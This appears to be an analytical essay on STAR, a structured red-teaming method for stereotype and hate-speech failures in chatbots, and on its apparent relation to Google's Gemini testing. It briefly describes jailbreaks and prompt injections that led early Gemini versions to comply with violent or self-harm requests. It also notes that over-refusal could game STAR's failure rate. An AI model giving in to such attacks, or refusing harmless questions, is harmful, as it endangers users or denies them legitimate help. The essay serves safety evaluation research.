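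Suvarna and colleagues address the lack of a standard by treating in-group labels as correct. They trained the same model on different sets of labels, and in-group labels gave the highest accuracy, 75.2% against 72.3% for out-group labels. But the test also used in-group labels as the right answers, which nearly guarantees this advantage. Training on a majority vote of both groups gave 74.9%, or about two fewer correct posts in a test set of 669.

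The argument from legitimacy, or standing, does not depend on these numbers. If the people who bear a harm have the better right to judge it, matching would be justified even if members flagged *less* than outsiders. On this view the *ModelCitizens* results favour matching, because outsiders condemned material that the people concerned consider harmless. But members' right to decide the label is not evidence that their labels are accurate, and it does not resolve cases where members disagree with each other.

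*Subjective Isms?* (2024) challenges the whole approach by separating hate from offence. It argues that offence is a personal experience, but a statement is hateful if it contains a stereotype that exists in the culture, regardless of who reads it or how they feel. If so, group members are still worth recruiting for their knowledge of the stereotypes, but their feelings, which STAR's form also invites, are not evidence about whether the rule was broken.

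### Does arbitration help?

STAR's answer to disagreement is a third rater who reads the written reasons of the first two. Weidinger and colleagues measured how much disagreement there was with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

STAR reports agreement of 0.50 on the four-point scale, meaning that raters disagreed half as much as they would have by chance. Reducing the scale to "broke" and "didn't break" gave 0.47. Weidinger and colleagues call this level of agreement reasonable and in line with earlier red teaming. The 0.50 is somewhat higher than the 0.30 to 0.47 that Suvarna and colleagues found for their eight groups, but it covers six policy areas, including some where professionals judged. There is no separate figure for hate speech or stereotypes.

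The evidence for arbitration itself is qualitative. Arbitrators usually agreed partly with each annotator and gave their own reasons. In one case, this produced a better-explained verdict than a majority vote would have. A user had complained of racism from a white woman, and the chatbot answered sympathetically but added that not all white women are racist. The arbitrator agreed that the chatbot should not call anyone racist because of race or gender, but decided that it had only acknowledged the user's experience and had rejected the generalisation.

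Weidinger and colleagues do not report how many dialogues went to arbitration, and in the instructions they tell participants only that it happens "rarely". They also do not test whether arbitration improves the labels, and arbitrators may simply follow whichever annotator writes more persuasively. One test would be to give the same disputed dialogues to two sets of third raters, one with the written reasons and one without, and see which set comes closer to the verdict of a large new panel.

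Weidinger and colleagues cite Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) and Barbara Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) for the view that disagreement on subjective tasks is information worth preserving. The case for a single verdict is practical, since a developer must eventually decide whether to change the model and can't do that just by noting that raters disagree.

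Both sides have a point, and STAR's records can serve both because they keep all three ratings. But if a summary uses only the final verdict, a dialogue that split the annotators and that the arbitrator thought "probably" broke the rule counts the same as one that everyone found outrageous. A developer choosing what to fix first would want to tell these cases apart, and reporting the split beside the verdict would take almost no extra work.

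### Should attackers match the target too?

Weidinger and colleagues also tested matching for the people who wrote the attacks. Attackers who belonged to the target group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of dialogues, against 29% for outsiders (p = 0.30). But attackers from the group got it to break at least one rule, assigned or not, in 41% of dialogues, against 35% for outsiders (p = 0.10). Neither difference is significant.

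This does not quite test the original idea that members' attacks would be more realistic, since a realistic attack can still fail. But there is no evidence here that matched attackers find more failures.

The South Korean study *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows how members of a stereotyped group can contribute to red teaming and how the work can harm them. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the capital's universities. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that prejudice. The participants rated 52 of their 82 attacks as successful.

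Participants drew heavily on their experience. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and had the chatbot play such a parent gossiping after an interview. Participants often judged the chatbot complicit when it failed to rebut a prejudiced remark. In STAR, outsiders were more likely to make this judgement than in-group raters. The study had no out-group for comparison, so it cannot show that outsiders would have done worse.

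Participants' distress and negative emotion rose, with effect sizes of about 1, which is large by convention. They became more conscious of stigma and thought less of their group's standing, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One participant said of the chatbot's replies that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". These effects appeared even though Kim and colleagues had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the distress came from being the target and how much from red teaming itself.

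Participants also described pride, a sense of agency and satisfaction at protecting others like themselves, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. For some, the same successful attack caused both pride and hurt. These benefits make it defensible to have informed volunteers carry out attacks that target their own group, but STAR's results give a team little reason to require it. There is better support for matching annotators to the group targeted. They also have to read hostile material about themselves, though, and Kim and colleagues did not measure how reading alone affects people.

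## How STAR relates to Gemini testing and to wider safety evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues do not say which model they tested in January 2024, but Google's account of testing Gemini 1.0 describes a method so similar to theirs that it was probably STAR or an early form of it.

The account appears in a revised version of *Gemini* (2023), a technical report by Google's Gemini team. The revision also covers Gemini Advanced, a chatbot that launched in February 2024. In a short passage, the team describes "Structured Red Teaming" of Ultra, their most capable model at the time. They tested a checkpoint from December 2023, a version of the model saved during development.

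### How close is the match?

| Feature | Structured red teaming of Gemini | STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Ultra, December 2023 checkpoint | Unnamed proprietary model |
| Date of testing | Not given | January 2024 |
| Demographic groups | Tests whether rule violations affect groups unequally | Targets 15 groups defined by race and gender |
| Expertise | Lived experience, medicine, fact-checking | The same three |
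| Adversariality | Compares different levels | Low, medium and high |
| Stated aims | Broad coverage of topics; more sensitive signals on stereotyping and hate speech | Even coverage; more sensitive annotation |
| Template instructions, matched raters, arbitration | Not described | All three |

Both papers also explain "sociotechnical" in nearly the same words, and both cite Selbst and colleagues for the point that people and technology are both "necessary in order to make the technology work as intended".

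The appendix to the STAR paper contains another clue to which model was tested. The rules came from a content policy that applied to the model, and the policy Weidinger and colleagues cite is Google's list of prohibited uses for generative AI. The model was therefore almost certainly Google's, and a December checkpoint of Ultra would have been an obvious one to test in January.

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart et al., 2024) describes how Google DeepMind evaluated Gemini. It reports that the company developed increasingly sophisticated sociotechnical methods for detecting discriminatory bias, first on its older models Gopher and Sparrow and then on Gemini. Three of the paper's authors also worked on STAR.

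Still, the passage on structured red teaming does not mention STAR, and the STAR paper never mentions Gemini. The evidence strongly suggests that both used the same method. It is less certain that the 8,360 STAR dialogues are the Gemini test, because the team could have run the method on several models or checkpoints. The evidence therefore doesn't justify quoting STAR's failure rates as Gemini Ultra's.

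### What the Gemini test found

The Gemini team found weaknesses across the content policy areas even at low adversariality, and a larger share of attacks succeeded at high adversariality. The team was still working on fixes. It did not report failure rates or say which rules or demographic groups had the worst results.

The failures at low adversariality are more worrying because those dialogues are closest to ordinary use. Such failures could reach users who weren't looking for harmful output, unlike someone who begs, threatens and tricks a chatbot into producing a slur.

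Aggressive attacks succeed more often, as expected, but the STAR paper does not show how much more often, because Weidinger and colleagues did not publish success rates for each level of adversariality. The size of the increase matters because a rise from 2% to 4% would suggest a model with rare lapses, while a rise from 5% to 60% would suggest safeguards that break down under aggressive attacks.

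The Gemini report also shows why a developer might want a method like STAR. The team ran standard bias benchmarks, including BBQ, which uses multiple-choice questions. Ultra's average bias score on BBQ was close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1, and accuracy on most of the bias datasets quickly approached 99%. The team concluded that they needed new measures covering more than binary gender and common stereotypes. STAR partly meets this need, since it targets non-binary people and intersections of demographic groups, and gives attackers many turns to draw out a stereotype.

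### The adversary simulations

The Gemini team also ran adversary simulations, which they call unstructured testing. For each simulation, the red team wrote a scenario describing the attacker's identity, abilities and goals, then played that attacker using whatever techniques they would expect such a person to use. The imagined attackers ranged from a determined amateur with several hours to spare but no advanced coding or prompt-writing skills to someone able to fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples).

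An attack succeeded if it achieved at least one of three goals borrowed from computer security: disrupting the service, making the system behave in ways its developers did not intend, or extracting private information. Simple attacks worked on early versions of the model. Some were jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and others were prompt injections, which slip unauthorised instructions into the input. These attacks got the model to comply with requests that involved promoting violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. The team reports that this finding let them address the problem in later models.

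A single success in a simulation is enough to show that a determined attacker can get in. But the team pursues whatever works, so the results cannot show how common a failure is or whether it affects one group more than another. Structured red teaming gives testers less freedom so that their results can be compared. A developer has good reason to do both, as Google did.

Google also tested the finished product with its own staff. In one exercise, 164 employees in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries and conversations to Gemini Advanced. STAR's participants were all in the US but produced about six times as many dialogues.

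### Google's red teaming since Gemini 1.0

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) lists STAR in a selection of recent research. Google writes that its risk research "directly informs" its launch evaluations, but that statement covers more than 300 papers. The report's section on red teaming does not mention STAR, matched raters or arbitration.

A year later, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) defined red teaming as "unstructured, adversarial testing" for risks that standard evaluations might miss. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team had completed more than 150 exercises by February 2025 and over 350 more in all of 2025. Google does not explain what counts as one exercise, and its description of this testing again leaves out matched raters and arbitration.

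The word "unstructured" in the 2026 definition may just be Google's usual wording rather than a sign that the company had abandoned STAR's approach. The Gemini 1.0 team had already written that red teaming includes "less structured processes", a few pages before describing their structured version, and Google uses similar wording in a guide for developers.

The evidence of a shift towards automation is clearer. In the 2025 report, Google describes training AI agents to find weaknesses in other AI systems, drawing on its work on the game-playing program AlphaGo. On its *Responsibility & Safety* page, Google describes automated red teaming as constant, realistic attacks on Gemini by an internal team. It credits the technique with significantly better protection against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while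 using a tool.

Security researchers write a diverse set of attacks for the version of Gemini that operates the Chrome browser, and language models then expand on them. Weidinger and colleagues had suggested a different division of labour for STAR, in which people would decide which risks to explore and handle borderline cases, while automated tools would explore the combinations of slots and find likely failures.

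The difference partly reflects the kind of failure being tested. If a hidden instruction tells a browser agent to make a purchase, a program can check whether the agent made it, but no program can check in the same way whether a compliment demeans Asian women. Automated attacks can therefore replace much of the human work on prompt injection without replacing STAR's annotators.

Google has also automated some of the judging. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues report that the teams testing Ultra used classifiers designed to emulate human raters because people could not keep up with the demand. Such a classifier can only be as sensitive to stereotypes as the ratings its developers use to build and check it. Matched ratings could help developers do both, even if matched raters no longer read every dialogue, but Google does not say whether it uses them this way.

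#### What the model cards add

Google's model cards, the short documents it publishes about each model, contain little on human red teaming. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, had criticized the Gemini 2.5 Pro card for omitting details such as red-teaming results. Bankston thought Google might not have finished its safety testing, or might be withholding results until the full release.

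Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promised more essential information than earlier cards. But the safety figures in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) come from automated evaluations "and not human evaluation or red teaming". They also measure only the change in performance relative to another model, not how often the model fails.

The most detailed recent document is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026. It has about ten pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, followed by a section on cybersecurity. Both topics concern what a model could help someone do, and they require different experts from the ones STAR recruits.

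Google publishes few details of its human red teaming, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept, changed or dropped matched raters and arbitration. The public record shows only that Google probably used STAR's method on Gemini around the start of 2024.

The pace of Gemini releases would be one reason to use STAR less. The index in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has 16 Gemini entries dated between January and early November 2026, or about one every 19 days. STAR took 3,236 hours of participants' time, so repeating it for all 16 would take about 52,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 26 full-time people. Google could easily afford that, but fitting a month of data collection into each release would be harder. Running STAR on major models and using automated tests for the rest would be a reasonable compromise.

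### What STAR measures and what it leaves out

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed a framework that divides safety evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers what a system produces, the human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on society, the economy and the environment. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues use a similar division and group red teaming with benchmarks as methods that centre on the model.

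STAR adds social judgement to a test of model output. Its hundreds of participants attack the model and judge its responses, but nobody measures how a conversation changes what they believe or do. Weidinger and colleagues describe red teaming as a test of model behaviour, as opposed to social impact.

The difference is easiest to see with false information. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer about an election, a fact-checker can establish that it broke the rule. But as Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues point out, this does not show whether the user will believe the answer or spot the error, or whether that varies between groups of users. Answering those questions requires an experiment with users.

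An experiment of this kind on stereotypes might ask managers to assess the same job applicants after reading either a stereotyped sketch or a neutral one. A study of systemic impact might compare hiring at firms before and after they adopted the chatbot. A high failure rate in STAR would be a reason to run these studies, but researchers could not use it to predict the results.

Hate speech can cause harm more directly, because a slur can hurt the person who reads it, whatever anyone does afterwards. A matched annotator's reaction is therefore some evidence of the harm. The evidence is imperfect because annotators are paid to look for violations in someone else's conversation. A user who sees the same remark while asking for help with a job application might be hurt much more, or might not notice it.

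There is a good argument for testing output anyway, because a red team can test a checkpoint before release, while retraining is still an option. Studies of real users and of society mostly come late. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, that people understand a technology's effects best once it is in wide use, when it is hardest to change.

Within the capability layer, STAR also does not measure helpfulness. It counts only rule violations, so a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score. The Gemini team describe balancing helpfulness with avoiding violations as a critical challenge in their safety training. A developer that used STAR as its only target could lower the failure rate by making the model refuse harmless questions about race or gender, which might be unfair to the people who ask them.

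### Improving a model and deciding whether to release it

Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues also distinguish two uses of evaluation. Development evaluations help the people building a model to improve it, and those people may run the same tests many times. Assurance evaluations inform the decision whether to release the model. For Gemini 1.0, a group outside the development team ran the assurance evaluations on data the developers could not see, and gave them only general findings.

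This separation guards against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to score well on it. If developers train a model on the test questions, a high score no longer shows that the model is safe.

STAR could be used for development or assurance, but the same dialogues should not be used for both. The annotators' written reasons would be most useful in development, because they explain what went wrong. For assurance, a separate group could have new red teamers attack the final model with the same template. The developers could not have trained on the new dialogues, and keeping the template fixed would make the results easier to compare with earlier rounds. Weidinger and colleagues published results for only one model, so nobody outside Google can tell how much the failure rate would vary between rounds.

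Fresh dialogues would not entirely remove the problem. Gemini 1.0's developers created safety training data by having language models write harmful requests from a policy area and a few keywords, such as "hate speech" plus words for a demographic group. This is similar to filling in STAR's slots for the rule and the demographic group. A model trained on one set of these combinations may do better on a test built from similar ones than with real users.

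One check would be whether models that fail less often in STAR also draw fewer complaints after release from the groups concerned. In a 2025 paper calling for a science of AI evaluation, Weidinger and colleagues likewise argued that measurements should reflect how systems perform in the real world.

### Should red teaming examine organisations too?

Some critics think that even well-designed tests of a model are misdirected, or at least too narrow. The research institute Data & Society argued in 2025 that red teaming should also examine the organisations that build AI systems and the settings in which people use them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that the choice of categories and metrics helps determine which harms a red team finds. If they are right, someone should examine how a company makes those choices.

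STAR is open to this criticism because Google wrote the rules, chose the groups and decided which findings to publish. The Gemini team also classed structured red teaming as a test of the model, whereas the product people use has safety filters and other features. Filters may stop some of the failures red teamers find, but a product that reads a user's documents or browses the web can fail in ways that don't show up in a text conversation.

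Under the STAR authors' own framework, no single method has to cover everything. STAR tests output, and other studies should test effects on users and society. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues call for methods beyond benchmarks and red teaming, and suggest dividing the work among those best placed to do each part. They also want independent evaluators to check companies' internal findings.

This answers the point about deployment fairly well, provided that someone does the other studies. It is less convincing about organisations, because the three layers concern a system's behaviour and its effects, and critics also want to know how the company decides what to test and what to fix. If matched annotators found a flattering stereotype in 10% of dialogues about some group, for example, someone would have to decide whether 10% is acceptable and whether a fix is worth the risk of more refusals,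 and STAR's procedure does not cover that decision.

Google DeepMind's internal bodies for such questions include a Responsibility and Safety Council of senior staff, who met before the first Gemini release to learn how to interpret the assurance evaluations. But the council is part of the company whose product it reviews. An outside reviewer could trace a sample of failures from the red-teaming records to the company's decision about each one, but Google would have to give the reviewer access to its internal records as well as its model.
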